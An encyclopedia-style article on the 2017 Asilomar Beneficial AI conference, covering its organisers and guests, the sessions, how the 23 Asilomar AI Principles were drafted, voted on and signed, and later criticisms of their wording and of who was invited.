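# The 2017 Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI and Its 23 Principles

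## The January 2017 meeting: who organised it, who came and what they discussed

Beneficial AI 2017 was a private conference on the future of artificial intelligence, held from 5 to 8 January 2017 at the Asilomar conference centre in Pacific Grove, California. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit founded in 2014 to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies, organised it. FLI brought together about 150 AI researchers, company leaders, economists, lawyers and philosophers to find out whether people in the field agreed on where AI should go. The meeting produced 23 short statements, now known as the Asilomar AI Principles. According to FLI's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), at least 90% of the participants supported each one.

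### Two earlier meetings

Asilomar already had a place in the history of science. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria, and some feared that a harmless gut bacterium might pick up a toxin gene or a cancer gene in the laboratory and carry it outside. In July 1974 a group led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues worldwide to halt this work until an international meeting could assess the danger. Scientists protested, but all complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

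The meeting took place at Asilomar in February 1975, with about 150 scientists, some lawyers and 16 journalists. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) concluded that most of the work could restart, behind barriers that matched the estimated risk of each experiment. At the lowest of four levels, researchers wore laboratory coats and did not eat at the bench. At the highest, they worked behind air locks, showered on the way out and used only bacteria whose growth they could confine to the laboratory. A few kinds of experiment, such as cloning DNA that contains toxin genes, were to wait. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines on this basis in July 1976. American legislators passed none of the laws they proposed, but the agency funded the vast majority of the research and could withhold its money.

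The AI meeting was only loosely parallel to the biologists' earlier meeting at Asilomar. The biologists had already paused some of their work and came to decide on particular experiments, and a single funder backed the outcome. The AI researchers had not paused anything, and many of them worked for companies over which no research agency had that kind of influence.

FLI's first conference, in San Juan, Puerto Rico, in January 2015, was the closer model. The programme in the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) includes economics, human-level AI, a possible "intelligence explosion", law and ethics, nearly the same topics as at Asilomar two years later. Two open letters and new funding followed. The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), which more than 11,000 people have signed, calls for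 research on making AI systems do what people want. The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), with more than 34,000 signatories, calls for a ban on offensive weapons that operate beyond meaningful human control. Elon Musk gave FLI $10 million, and in July 2015 the institute announced about $7 million in grants to 37 research teams, funded by Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project, as Kumar (2015) reported in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*.

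Conn (2015) wrote in *The AI Wars*, an account of a December 2015 symposium, that few AI researchers had worried about safety at the start of that year. By December, most of the symposium's speakers accepted that someone should work on it, though they disagreed about when. Yann LeCun, who ran AI research at Facebook, and Andrew Ng, chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, both later came to Asilomar. In 2015 they thought human-level AI was too distant to spend time on. Ng compared the worry to worrying about the difficulties of travelling to Alpha Centauri, but he also called unemployment the biggest challenge ahead.

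### Organisers, sponsors and guests

Conn (2017), in *Beneficial AI 2017*, FLI's own record of the event, names a scientific organising committee of seven:

- Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at MIT
- Eric Horvitz of Microsoft
- Peter Norvig, director of research at Google
- Francesca Rossi of the University of Padova and IBM
- Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, co-author with Norvig of the standard AI textbook
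- Bart Selman of Cornell University
- Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT

All seven had sat on the eleven-member committee for the Puerto Rico conference. The four members who did not return were Murray Shanahan of Imperial College and three founders of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London: Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. Horvitz does not appear on the programme or in the list of attendees.

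The local organisers were Anthony Aguirre, Meia Chita-Tegmark, Ariel Conn, Tucker Davey, Viktoriya Krakovna, Janos Kramar, Richard Mallah, Lucas Perry and Tegmark. The sponsors were Musk, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the investor Alexander Tamas, the Open Philanthropy Project, and the Center for Brains, Minds, and Machines. Musk, Tallinn and Tamas attended.

About 150 guests seem to have attended. IIIM's *Tech Leaders establish 23 Principles for ensuring Beneficial A.I* (2017), from one participant's Icelandic institute, puts attendance at 150. The caption to FLI's group photograph covers 141 people, one of them unidentified, and adds 16 who missed the picture. Hassabis and the computer scientist Rao Kambhampati are on the programme but in neither list, which brings the total to 159. Nine of these were the local organisers, leaving 150 guests.

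They fell roughly into these groups, some of which overlap:

- **AI companies and laboratories.** LeCun, Ng, Norvig, Ray Kurzweil of Google, Tom Gruber of Apple, Guru Banavar of IBM, the three DeepMind founders, and Sam Altman and Dario Amodei of OpenAI, which was then a year old.
- **Technology executives and investors.** Musk, Larry Page and Eric Schmidt of Google, Reid Hoffman of LinkedIn.
- **University computer scientists.** Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, Russell and Anca Dragan of Berkeley, Daniela Rus of MIT, Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State.
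- **Specialists in AI risk.** Nick Bostrom of Oxford, author of the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).
- **Economists, psychologists and philosophers.** Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee of MIT, Jeffrey Sachs of Columbia, Daniel Kahneman, David Chalmers, Margaret Boden.
- **Law, government and campaign groups.** The law professor Ryan Calo, Jason Matheny of the US intelligence research agency IARPA, Irakli Beridze of the UN's crime and justice institute, Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch, Anthony Romero of the American Civil Liberties Union.

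The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt also attended. Patrick Lin, a philosopher of technology who was there, told Conn (2017) in *Patrick Lin Interview* that the mix of attendees was unlike that at any other AI conference he had been to.

### The grantees' workshop

A more technical workshop for researchers funded by the Future of Life Institute ran from 3 to 5 January, before the main conference. Its first session was on value alignment, which means designing an AI system so that its goals and behaviour fit human values. Explaining the problem to the institute, Dragan said that robots will not revolt but will optimise whatever people tell them to optimise, so people had better specify the world they actually want.

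Nobody can write that specification down in full. One way round this is inverse reinforcement learning, which the blogger Scott Alexander described as the cutting edge of the subject in Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer chooses a goal and the system learns behaviour that scores well on it. The inverse method infers the goal from the behaviour, so a machine might learn human values by watching what people do. Alexander saw one obstacle in the fact that people often act against their own values, and another in the possibility that they have no consistent goal for a machine to find. If they don't, a system that assumed they did could predict human behaviour very well and still get morality badly wrong.

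A related proposal is to design the machine to be uncertain about its goal. It would treat each reward as evidence about what people want, and would have a reason to let them switch it off, since a person trying to do so might have a better understanding of the goal. Alexander reported that the technical people at the meeting thought this was possible, but only if researchers rebuilt reinforcement learning from the ground up.

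Wednesday's second session, on verification and safe self-modification, ended with a panel on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves itself or builds better successors, which can then do the same. The panel's title listed three possibilities, "fast takeoff, slow takeoff or no takeoff". The speed matters because a slow takeoff leaves people time to notice and correct mistakes. Undark's *When Artificial Intelligence Gets Too Clever by Half* (2017) describes a fast takeoff, in which a modestly capable general AI improves itself to pursue its goals better and quickly overtakes humanity. It also gives the sceptics' reply that the AI of the day worked only on specific tasks and had little in common with the kind of system this scenario requires.

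On Thursday a "red team" of Amodei, Yudkowsky, Eric Drexler, Jan Leike and Percy Liang discussed what could go wrong with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task about as well as a person. Bostrom and others then spoke about governance.

### The main conference

The Friday afternoon sessions were about economics. Ng, Norvig, Rus, Suleyman and the computer scientist Moshe Vardi discussed how AI was automating and augmenting work, and then McAfee, Sachs, Schmidt and Hoffman discussed the wider economy. McAfee showed data that the creation of middle-class jobs had fallen sharply since the 1980s, but argued that better education and more entrepreneurship could reverse the decline.

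According to Alexander, most of the economists thought technological unemployment was real and already under way. One of them used horses to answer the familiar argument that machines have always created new work. The number of horses rose after the stirrup made them more useful, and rose again when the railway took over their long journeys, but fell after the car arrived. Past inventions may likewise have increased the demand for human labour, while AI may reduce it. Alexander wondered whether economists who go to AI conferences are typical of their profession, so he checked a standing survey of leading economists and found them uncertain, though leaning the same way.

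Saturday morning's topic was whether and when human-level AI would arrive. Hassabis, Kurzweil and LeCun gave talks. Hassabis and LeCun then joined a panel with Bengio, Dragan, Banavar, Gruber, Jürgen Schmidhuber and Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and was an outspoken sceptic about superintelligence.

The afternoon discussion turned to superintelligence, which Tegmark, in *Life 3.0*, defines as general intelligence far beyond the human level. Nine people sat on the main panel: Bostrom, Chalmers, Hassabis, Kurzweil, Musk, Russell, Selman, Tallinn and the writer Sam Harris. Metz (2018), in *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots*, reports that the panellists took turns answering whether superintelligence was possible. Everyone said yes until Musk, who said no, and the room laughed because everyone knew that he thought it both possible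 and very dangerous. The panel's agreement is weaker evidence of opinion in the field than it looks, because the question was about possibility, not dates, and LeCun, Ng and Etzioni were all on other panels.

Lin instead came away from that discussion remembering Kurzweil and Harris's argument that even a perfectly aligned AI would leave the social and political problem of people abusing it. A second panel, with Amodei, Legg, Soares, Krakovna, Mallah and Stefano Ermon of Stanford, discussed what technical researchers could do straight away.

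Sunday morning covered law, policy and ethics. Altman, Calo, Google's general counsel Kent Walker, the attorney Matt Scherer and the researcher Kate Crawford were on the law panel, and Matheny, Goose, Romero and Beridze were on the governance panel. Many of the lawyers and political scientists concentrated on autonomous weapons. Opaque decisions were another recurring theme of the conference. Alexander gives the example of a prisoner who asks why he was denied parole and learns that nobody can find out.

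### What stayed private

In Puerto Rico FLI had kept the media out and shared nobody's remarks without permission. At Asilomar it published talks and slides only with the speaker's approval, under an agreement it called a "FrieNDA", a pun on NDA (non-disclosure agreement). Most speakers evidently agreed, since Conn links to video of every panel at the main conference. Slides from many of the workshop talks are available, but there are no recordings, so the arguments made in the takeoff and red-team panels are not public.

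Conference policy also discouraged participants from reporting who said what, so that nobody would hold back for fear of being quoted, and Alexander's notes leave most speakers unnamed. As a result, the events on stage are well documented, but there is little record of the breakout sessions, where small groups argued over the draft principles. By contrast, 16 reporters attended the biologists' 1975 meeting.

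### Two accounts of the mood

Alexander was a sympathetic guest who neither worked in AI nor helped run the event. He saw it partly as a "coming-out party" for work on AI safety. The audience warmly received a talk that urged researchers to stop treating safety as a taboo. The speaker described a postdoc who hid his interest in safety from his professor, then learned that the professor was hiding the same interest from everyone else. The superintelligence afternoon was surrounded by sessions on jobs, weapons and biased algorithms, which gave cautious researchers a respectable reason to come. Once there, they heard prestigious colleagues applaud safety work. Alexander thought the conference succeeded wildly at making everyone believe that everyone agreed, in a way "not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed".

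Cade Metz based his Wired article, *The AI Threat Isn't Skynet. It's the End of the Middle Class*, on the released videos and interviews with participants. He wrote that researchers discussed machines escaping human control but were also concerned about AI's more immediate effect on the economy. Etzioni called talk of superintelligence a distraction from what is real. McAfee said that, on current trends, "people are going to rise up well before the machines do", and several leading AI researchers then told him in the hallways that he was underestimating the speed of change. Neither man liked the idea of a universal basic income. McAfee expected it to weaken the incentive to start businesses, and Etzioni doubted that it would give people dignity.

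Metz names only these two, and both were known for such views. But Dan Weld of the University of Washington, who signed the principles, also told the Future of Life Institute that he worried much more about job loss than about Skynet, the killer AI in the *Terminator* films.

Alexander also noticed a gap in the guest list. The guests were mostly Americans and Europeans, and Ng was the only speaker on the main programme with a Chinese employer. Some of the political scientists were thinking about arms races. If two teams are equally close to superintelligence and the first to reach it gains a great advantage, both will probably skip the safety tests. Regulation might prevent this within one country, but preventing it between countries would take cooperation. Some guests were well connected to their own governments, but the group realised it had no comparable contacts among AI researchers in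 China or Russia. Alexander asked any Chinese or Russian AI scientists who read his blog to get in touch.

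## How the principles were drafted, voted on and signed

While planning the conference, the Future of Life Institute read existing reports on the opportunities and threats of AI and compiled a long list of the views in them on how to manage the technology. It then looked for overlaps, simplified the list where it could, and drafted a first set of principles.

FLI does not name the reports. Lin, the philosopher of technology, mentioned earlier lists by Stanford University, the engineers' association IEEE and the White House when he explained to Conn why he had signed. He saw FLI's text as a "meta-analysis" of such proposals and thought consolidating them was more useful than writing another list from scratch.

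Before the conference, FLI asked attendees to suggest improvements and additions to a draft list of principles, and revised the list significantly in response. At Asilomar, small groups went through the new version in detail. They added several principles, reworded others, and in several cases wrote competing versions of the same principle. FLI then surveyed all the attendees on how much they supported each version, and kept the 23 principles that at least 90% of them supported.

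The schedule published by Conn has two two-hour breakout sessions at the main conference, on Friday and Saturday afternoon. Even if the groups spent all four hours on the principles, they had only about ten minutes for each of the 23, and less once the rejected drafts are included.

### At the tables

Alexander, who covered much of the conference on his blog Slate Star Codex, sat in on one of these discussions over lunch. He wrote that most of the drafts were "generic platitudes", such as that everybody should benefit from AI, and that it was hilarious to watch a bunch of geniuses debate them. The discussion at his own table went well. A Harvard philosophy professor moderated it, explained the moral idea behind each draft, and led the group to what seemed in hindsight the obviously correct answer. Friends at other tables described reactions ranging from eye-rolling to deep emotional investment,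 and his girlfriend reported that some tables "did everything short of come to blows".

Part of the reason people nearly fought over platitudes may be that they came from such different professions. Lin told Gizmodo that the principles were an attempt to set standards "in a field that has no cohesive identity". Doctors, lawyers and architects have required training and licences, so it is clear who their codes of ethics apply to. But anyone who can write code is in effect a programmer, and AI also draws in statisticians, roboticists and data scientists. Lin thought this would make it very hard to give the industry a professional code. A sentence that sounds empty to a philosopher might also sound like a commitment to an engineer or a company's lawyer.

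Alexander's story also suggests that the moderator affected how many wordings a table sent back. A persuasive professor could get the table to settle on one, but people who were still arguing would presumably send back two.

### What the 90% threshold does

According to Gizmodo, FLI's organisers wanted a high bar. In a hypothetical vote of 150 people, a principle would need 135 supporters, so 16 objectors would block it.

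Suppose the discussion groups have produced two versions of a principle about testing. The precise version specifies which systems developers must test and who checks the results, and 120 people (80%) support it. The vague version states only that developers should take testing seriously, and 140 people (93%) support it. The vague version goes on the list, even if all 120 supporters of the precise version strongly prefer that one. A threshold of this kind favors wording that few people object to, regardless of how much anyone wants it.

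The procedure probably made the principles vaguer, but the threshold was not the only cause. Alexander was complaining about drafts that had not yet gone to the final survey. The organisers had started by looking for overlap between many reports, which already favours statements most people can accept.

The Capability Caution principle asks people to avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI, because there is no consensus on them. Dan Weld of the University of Washington agreed with it as a scientist, but told FLI that it bothered him because it seemed to imply that superhuman AI was an immediate danger. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville also endorsed it, and concluded that researchers should assume AI will become as capable as possible and prepare for that. Both men signed, but readers can infer very little from their agreement about what either of them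 thinks anyone should do.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and one of the local organisers, defended this looseness. The first principle calls for "beneficial intelligence" without defining it, and he told Gizmodo that he hoped people would interpret it in many ways. He cared that developers think about the consequences of their tools at all, instead of only making them stronger and faster. This is a reasonable aim for a first statement in a new field, but the loose wording makes the 90% figure less impressive, since people who interpret a principle differently can all vote for it.

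The threshold also applied to each principle separately, so it does not guarantee that anyone supported the whole list. In the invented example, 15 people objecting to each of the 23 principles would make 345 objections, or more than two per voter. If the objections were spread evenly, nobody would support all 23 principles. If they fell at random, about 13 people would. If the same 15 people objected every time, the other 135 would support the whole list.

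Determining which of these is closest to the truth would require the survey results, but FLI's account of the process omits the response rates for both surveys, the score for each principle and the rejected drafts. Tegmark recounts the conference in the epilogue to *Life 3.0*, where he says the list was meant to reflect extremely broad consensus across the field.

The response rate could matter a lot. If only 100 of 150 attendees had answered the final survey, a principle could have passed with 90 votes, or 60% of the people at the conference. The rejected drafts also matter, because they would show whether the threshold removed a few eccentric suggestions or most of the specific ones.

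Despite these gaps, FLI did consult everyone at the meeting. At another AI conference on the same site in April 2026, the organisers wrote the conclusions themselves. *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) is a text that the conference's secretariat adopted based on discussions among more than 100 experts. Despite its name, it is separate from the 23 principles of 2017.

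### The signatures

Voting and signing were separate. Participants gave their views on each version of each principle, while signatories, many of whom never went to Asilomar, signed the complete list. Grebey's *Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk Endorse 23 Principles for A.I* quotes FLI's original post, which described the signatories as "those wishing to associate their name with the list". The post also called the collection "by no means comprehensive" and open to differing interpretations. FLI has since rewritten the post, leaving out those caveats and calling the principles one of the most influential sets of their kind.

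The principles came out in January 2017, and people signed quickly. GeekWire reported hundreds of names that month. On 31 January, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference* put the number at more than 1,500, and by early February it was about 2,300. The latest breakdown is in the text of a California Legislature resolution about the principles, *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023). The middle row of the table comes from an outdated sentence in the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), which gives a newer total of 5,720 higher on the page.

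| Date of count | AI and robotics researchers | Others | Total | Researchers' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early February 2017 | 892 | 1,445 | 2,337 | 38% |
| Undated | 1,200 | 2,342 | 3,542 | 34% |
| 2023 | 1,797 | 3,923 | 5,720 | 31% |

About two-fifths of the signatures arrived within weeks. The share of researchers among signatories fell as the list grew. The total on FLI's page is the same as in 2023, although the page still has a form for new signatures.

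The page is dated 11 August 2017, but the principles appeared earlier. In its *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017), dated 2 February, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) was already asking readers to join the thousands who had signed. Other dates on the site are also unreliable. *FLI Open Letters*, FLI's index of its campaigns, dates the letter on research priorities that followed the Puerto Rico conference to October 2015, but economists had published a letter inspired by it in June of that year. The dates may show when FLI put up the current web pages.

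*FLI August, 2018 Newsletter* (Kumar, 2018) names several well-known signatories who had been at the conference: Demis Hassabis, Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk, Ray Kurzweil, Tom Gruber of Apple, Anthony Romero of the American Civil Liberties Union, Tasha McCauley and Joseph Gordon-Levitt. It also names Stephen Hawking and Jeff Dean of Google, who are not on FLI's lists of attendees and so seem to have signed without attending.

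The total number of signatures is harder to interpret. FLI's current rules for open letters require every published signature to pass an email check, spam and duplicate filters, and a staff review. FLI marks a signature as "verified" only if it has also contacted the person directly or found a public declaration. These checks help to show that signatories are real people, but not how carefully they read the 23 principles. The total is also modest by FLI's standards. Its 2015 letter on autonomous weapons has six times as many signatures, and its 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence has more than 134,000. Both make a single demand, which is easier to publicise than a list, so the comparison is weak evidence of how popular the principles were.

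### The dispute over who was invited

FLI chose the group that all of these percentages describe, and *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) makes this its main objection. The paper argues that the public had no chance to shape the meeting's agenda or discussion, and that people with a financial interest in AI used the meeting to strengthen their control over how society governs the technology. It also accuses FLI of promoting longtermism, the view that protecting people in the distant future should be a leading moral priority, at the expense of people AI already harms.

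Blue and Hogan rest much of their case on the biologists' 1975 meeting at Asilomar, though they do not present it as a model of democracy. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, argues that its real legacy is an approach in which scientists govern themselves, and Stilgoe points out that the researchers who set its agenda would also be subject to its rules. But Blue and Hogan think the 2017 meeting was worse in two ways. Wealthy individuals and technology institutions coordinated it, whereas publicly funded scientists had led the 1975 meeting. It also took up speculative dangers, while the biologists had kept to laboratory hazards they understood.

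Paul Berg, who led the 1975 Asilomar conference, wrote in 2008 that scientists from public institutions should work out regulation with the public as early as possible, because once corporate scientists dominate a field it is too late. Many of the 1975 organisers had returned to Asilomar in 2000 with philosophers, lawyers and officials. The group agreed that the old model no longer worked, because opinion had become too polarised for consensus and commercial interests had undermined scientists' claim to govern themselves. They recommended involving a wider range of people. FLI partly did this by inviting economists, lawyers and campaigners, but it did not solve the problem of commercial interests. Two of the sponsors, Musk and Tallinn, also signed the principles.

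The threshold makes this more serious than Blue and Hogan realise. The main programme lists at least 16 speakers with company affiliations, excluding OpenAI, which was then a nonprofit. In a vote of 150 people, 16 votes were just enough to block a principle. There is no sign that these speakers voted together, and one of them was Kate Crawford of Microsoft, whose later book on the costs of AI Blue and Hogan cite with approval. Any other group of that size had the same power, but a veto can only keep principles off the list, so it is most useful to people who are content with few obligations.

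Several of Blue and Hogan's facts are wrong, however. They write that more than 1,000 people attended, but only about 150 did. They describe Meredith Whittaker as conspicuously absent, but the caption to FLI's group photograph names her in the seated row. They also list the Distributed AI Research Institute as absent, but it did not exist until 2021. They say that many sessions were about ways to circumvent regulation, but the session titles do not support this, and the law session was about how to make legal systems and treaties fairer and bring them up to date with AI.

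These mistakes weaken the suggestion that no critics attended, since Whittaker and Crawford were both there, and Romero and Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch spoke on a panel. The rest of the objection still holds. The other five scholars it names, including Timnit Gebru and Joy Buolamwini, do not appear among the attendees, and the meeting's smaller size made it, if anything, more exclusive.

Explaining FLI's approach at the time, Aguirre told Gizmodo that the organisers wanted a very diverse set of people but also wanted to ground the process in the knowledge of developers, who understand what systems are being built, what they can do and where they may be going. Involving developers also had a practical purpose, because nobody could enforce the principles and they would have no effect unless developers accepted them.

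This argument is strongest for the technical principles. Under the safety principle, systems should be verifiably safe "where applicable and feasible", and it takes an engineer to judge what is feasible. The argument is much weaker for the principles on privacy, liberty and the sharing of wealth. A machine-learning researcher knows no more than anyone else about how a society should divide its income, and the people who would gain or lose from that division had no vote.

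The public could comment afterwards, but the text was already final, and Gizmodo noted when it came out that there was no procedure for updating it. The Future of Life Institute's *Discussion About the Asilomar AI Principles* links to articles on the principles and interviews with 15 researchers, and invites polite, on-topic disagreement. FLI also translated the principles into Chinese, German, Japanese, Korean and Russian.

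## What the 23 principles say

The principles fit on about one page, and the Future of Life Institute groups them under three headings. Each principle is a single sentence, though the second also lists four sample research questions.

| Principle | In short |
|---|---|
| **Research issues** | |
| 1. Research Goal | Research should aim for beneficial intelligence, not undirected intelligence |
| 2. Research Funding | Money for AI should come with money for research on making it beneficial |
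| 3. Science-Policy Link | AI researchers and policymakers should have a healthy exchange |
| 4. Research Culture | Researchers and developers should cooperate, trust each other and be open |
| 5. Race Avoidance | Teams should cooperate so that nobody cuts corners on safety |
| **Ethics and values** | |
| 6. Safety | Systems should be safe and secure for their whole working life |
| 7. Failure Transparency | If a system causes harm, people should be able to find out why |
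| 8. Judicial Transparency | A system involved in a court's decision should give an explanation that a human authority can audit |
| 9. Responsibility | Builders of advanced AI share responsibility for its moral consequences |
| 10. Value Alignment | Highly autonomous systems should have goals and behaviour that fit human values |
| 11. Human Values | Systems should respect dignity, rights, freedoms and cultural diversity |
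| 12. Personal Privacy | People should have access to the data they generate, and control over it |
| 13. Liberty and Privacy | AI must not unreasonably restrict liberty through its use of personal data |
| 14. Shared Benefit | AI should benefit and empower as many people as possible |
| 15. Shared Prosperity | The wealth AI creates should go to all of humanity |
| 16. Human Control | Humans should choose how and whether to delegate decisions |
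| 17. Non-subversion | Those who control very advanced AI should improve civic processes, not subvert them |
| 18. AI Arms Race | There should be no arms race in lethal autonomous weapons |
| **Longer-term issues** | |
| 19. Capability Caution | People should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI |
| 20. Importance | Planning for advanced AI should match how profoundly it could change life on Earth |
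| 21. Risks | Work to reduce risks must match their expected impact |
| 22. Recursive Self-Improvement | Systems designed to improve or copy themselves must be under strict controls |
| 23. Common Good | Superintelligence should serve widely shared ideals and all of humanity |

### Who has to do what

Nineteen of the principles use the word "should", and three (13, 21 and 22) use "must". Principle 9 uses neither and only describes designers and builders as "stakeholders in the moral implications" of advanced AI. How strict each of the three "must" principles is depends on a word that the text doesn't define. AI must not "unreasonably" curtail liberty, work on risks must be "commensurate" with their expected impact, and controls on self-improving systems must be "strict".

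The meaning of "commensurate" in principle 21 can matter a lot. When Conn asked Lin about the principle, Lin imagined a catastrophe that would affect everyone in the world but had a probability of 0.000001%. A common way to compare risks is to multiply the probability by the damage. If the catastrophe killed all of the roughly 7.5 billion people alive in 2017, this would give 75 expected deaths, enough to justify a modest safety budget. If the calculation also included a quadrillion people who might otherwise live in the future, it would give 10 million. Lin, who signed the principles, worried that such large numbers would mislead people. Yampolskiy, who also signed, welcomed the multiplication when asked about the same principle in *Roman Yampolskiy Interview* (Conn, 2017), and concluded that nothing could be more important than avoiding extinction.

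Few of the principles specify who should act. Principle 5 names teams that develop AI, principle 9 names designers and builders, and principles 3 and 4 mention researchers, developers and policymakers. Most of the others have a grammatical subject such as "AI systems" or "economic prosperity". A company, a government and a customer can all agree with such a sentence and leave the work to each other. Weld made this complaint about principle 18, on an AI arms race, in the Future of Life Institute's *Dan Weld Interview*. A race takes two sides, and he expected each to say "Hey, I'm not racing!" while making its own weapons more accurate.

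Principle 18 also opposes only an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons, not the weapons themselves. It is weaker than FLI's 2015 open letter, which called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. The German historian Malte Rehbein, in *Die „Asilomar AI Principles“ zu Künstlicher Intelligenz*, infers that the signatories have nothing against autonomous weapons, but that goes too far given the earlier letter.

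Other principles have qualifiers that limit when they apply. Under principle 6, systems should be verifiably safe only "where applicable and feasible". In *Susan Schneider Interview* (Conn, 2017), the philosopher Susan Schneider said she did not know how anyone could verify a superintelligent program that constantly rewrote its own code. If no one can, principle 6 does not require verification in the case where it would matter most.

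Principle 9 also differs in Schneider's interview, where it gives designers an "obligation and responsibility" to shape the consequences of their work, rather than the published "responsibility and opportunity". The interview may quote an earlier draft that was softened before publication.

### Beneficial to whom?

The most detailed criticism of the text came from the Federation of German Scientists, which grew out of a 1957 protest against nuclear armament. Its *Policy Paper on the Asilomar Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (Bartosch, Bauberger and colleagues, 2018) calls the principles an excellent starting point for discussion but finds fault with most of them. Principle 1, for example, contrasts "undirected" with "beneficial" intelligence, although something undirected can be useful and something tightly controlled can be harmful. The principle also leaves open who decides what is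 beneficial, even though autonomous weapons, for instance, are very useful to the companies that make them.

Lin had a related worry about principles 1 and 14. Few things benefit everybody, so maximising benefit usually means going against some people's interests. He thought engineers who adopted this aim would be accepting consequentialism without realising it. This ethical theory judges actions by their results, and in some cases it could approve of severely harming a few people to make many others happier. Principle 11 mentions rights, but the text doesn't rank them against total benefit.

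The German authors also doubted that researchers were free to follow principles 4 and 5. Most work for a company or a government. If cooperating with a rival conflicted with profit or national security, they might have to risk their jobs, or even prison, to do it. And in 2018 there were no agreed safety standards for teams to uphold. Aguirre accepted that openness between competitors would be difficult, but told Gizmodo that the Partnership on AI, an industry group, might make the benefits of taking part outweigh the drawbacks of sharing information.

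Aguirre defended the vague wording as useful at such an early stage. That defence works well for principle 1, because people who disagree about what is beneficial can still agree to ask the question. It works less well for principle 22, because somebody eventually has to decide whether a safety measure is strict enough. Aguirre also said that people should take AI's risks more seriously as it becomes more capable. By that reasoning, the principles should have become more precise over time, but the text includes no procedure for revising them.

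### Whose values?

Principle 10 is about systems that pursue the wrong goal. In *How Do We Align Artificial Intelligence with Human Values?* (Conn, 2017), Stuart Russell compares the problem to the story of King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold. He only wanted to be rich, but his food and his loved ones turned to gold too.

Principle 10 offers no way to choose between people who want different things, a problem that doesn't arise in the Midas story because Midas was one person with one wish. If an AI system advises a doctor about a dying patient, the patient may want to go home, the family may want every possible treatment, and the hospital may want to free the bed. The principle may not apply to this case, because it covers only "highly autonomous" systems and here the doctor makes the decision.

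Francesca Rossi, who had helped organise the conference, wanted to close this second gap by extending the principle to systems that work closely with people, including those where a human has the final say, so that the person can be sure the machine shares their values. In the hospital, however, that person would be the doctor, not the patient. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales wanted to delete the word "highly". Bengio wanted to weaken the principle to something like "we'll do our best", because he thought it might be impossible to assure complete alignment when many human values are innate and machines may be unable to learn them.

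Lin raised a more basic objection, telling Gizmodo that people at Asilomar had talked a lot about alignment but hardly discussed which values they meant. He thought technologists were understandably uncomfortable with the question, but that an AI perfectly aligned with the wrong values would be a terrible technology or even a weapon.

Asking people what they want, or watching what they choose, would not be enough. DeepMind (2020) pointed out that preferences can be irrational, malicious or based on false information. People who live with poverty or discrimination may also lower their expectations to avoid disappointment, and a system that learned from those expectations would offer them less.

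Principle 11 comes closer to an answer, since it covers all AI systems and names some values: dignity, rights, freedoms and cultural diversity. But these can conflict, for instance when a culture denies rights to women. The "widely shared ethical ideals" in principle 23 can also conflict. Bartosch and colleagues note that a woman's right to an abortion and the protection of unborn life each have more than a billion supporters.

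Schneider thought shared ideals would need to have very little content, because people disagree more as the details increase. They can disagree even about a rule as simple as not harming humans. A utilitarian might sacrifice one person for the greater good, while a follower of Kant would not do so without that person's consent.

### Data people generate and data about them

All the researchers who spoke to Conn (2017) for *Can We Ensure Privacy in the Era of Big Data?* agreed with principle 12. The article also describes a good test case, in which the American retailer Target worked out that a teenager was pregnant before her family knew. Under the principle, she should have been able to see and control the shopping data she generated. But Target itself drew the conclusion that she was pregnant, and the principle does not mention conclusions drawn from data.

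Bartosch and colleagues think this leaves out by far the largest part of personal data, including what others record about a person and what AI works out by combining records. They would require consent before anyone collects or links such data, and would give people a right to have it deleted. Guruduth Banavar of IBM, who signed the principles, also went further than the text, saying he wanted to control how AI builds a "persona" of him from his data.

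Principle 13 might help the teenager, because under it the use of AI on personal data must not "unreasonably curtail people's real or perceived liberty." Rehbein and his German co-authors object that the word "unreasonably" permits some restrictions on liberty, which is a little unfair because the law permits some too. Their better point is that the principle doesn't specify who decides what is reasonable, whereas in a democracy only courts may restrict basic freedoms, and only under strict conditions.

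Hibbard (2017), in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, raises a different objection, that principle 12 does not cover how others use the data. Even if "control" includes control over use, people cannot control a use they do not know about, and this was part of the reason Hibbard refused to sign.

### Hibbard's refusal

Bill Hibbard, who writes about the safety and ethics of AI, thought the principles on transparency were much too narrow. Principle 7 is about finding out why a system caused harm, and principle 8 is about the courts. Principle 4 also mentions transparency, but only among researchers and developers. Hibbard had been a guest at the Puerto Rico conference, but FLI did not invite him to Asilomar.

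Hibbard expected many effects of advanced AI to be too subtle for people to notice. Advertisers already pay for free internet services in exchange for placing persuasive messages in them. If children learn to talk by talking with machines that have the same business model, those machines could shape their opinions without anyone noticing a harm to investigate. So he wanted developers to tell the public the purpose and means of every advanced AI system.

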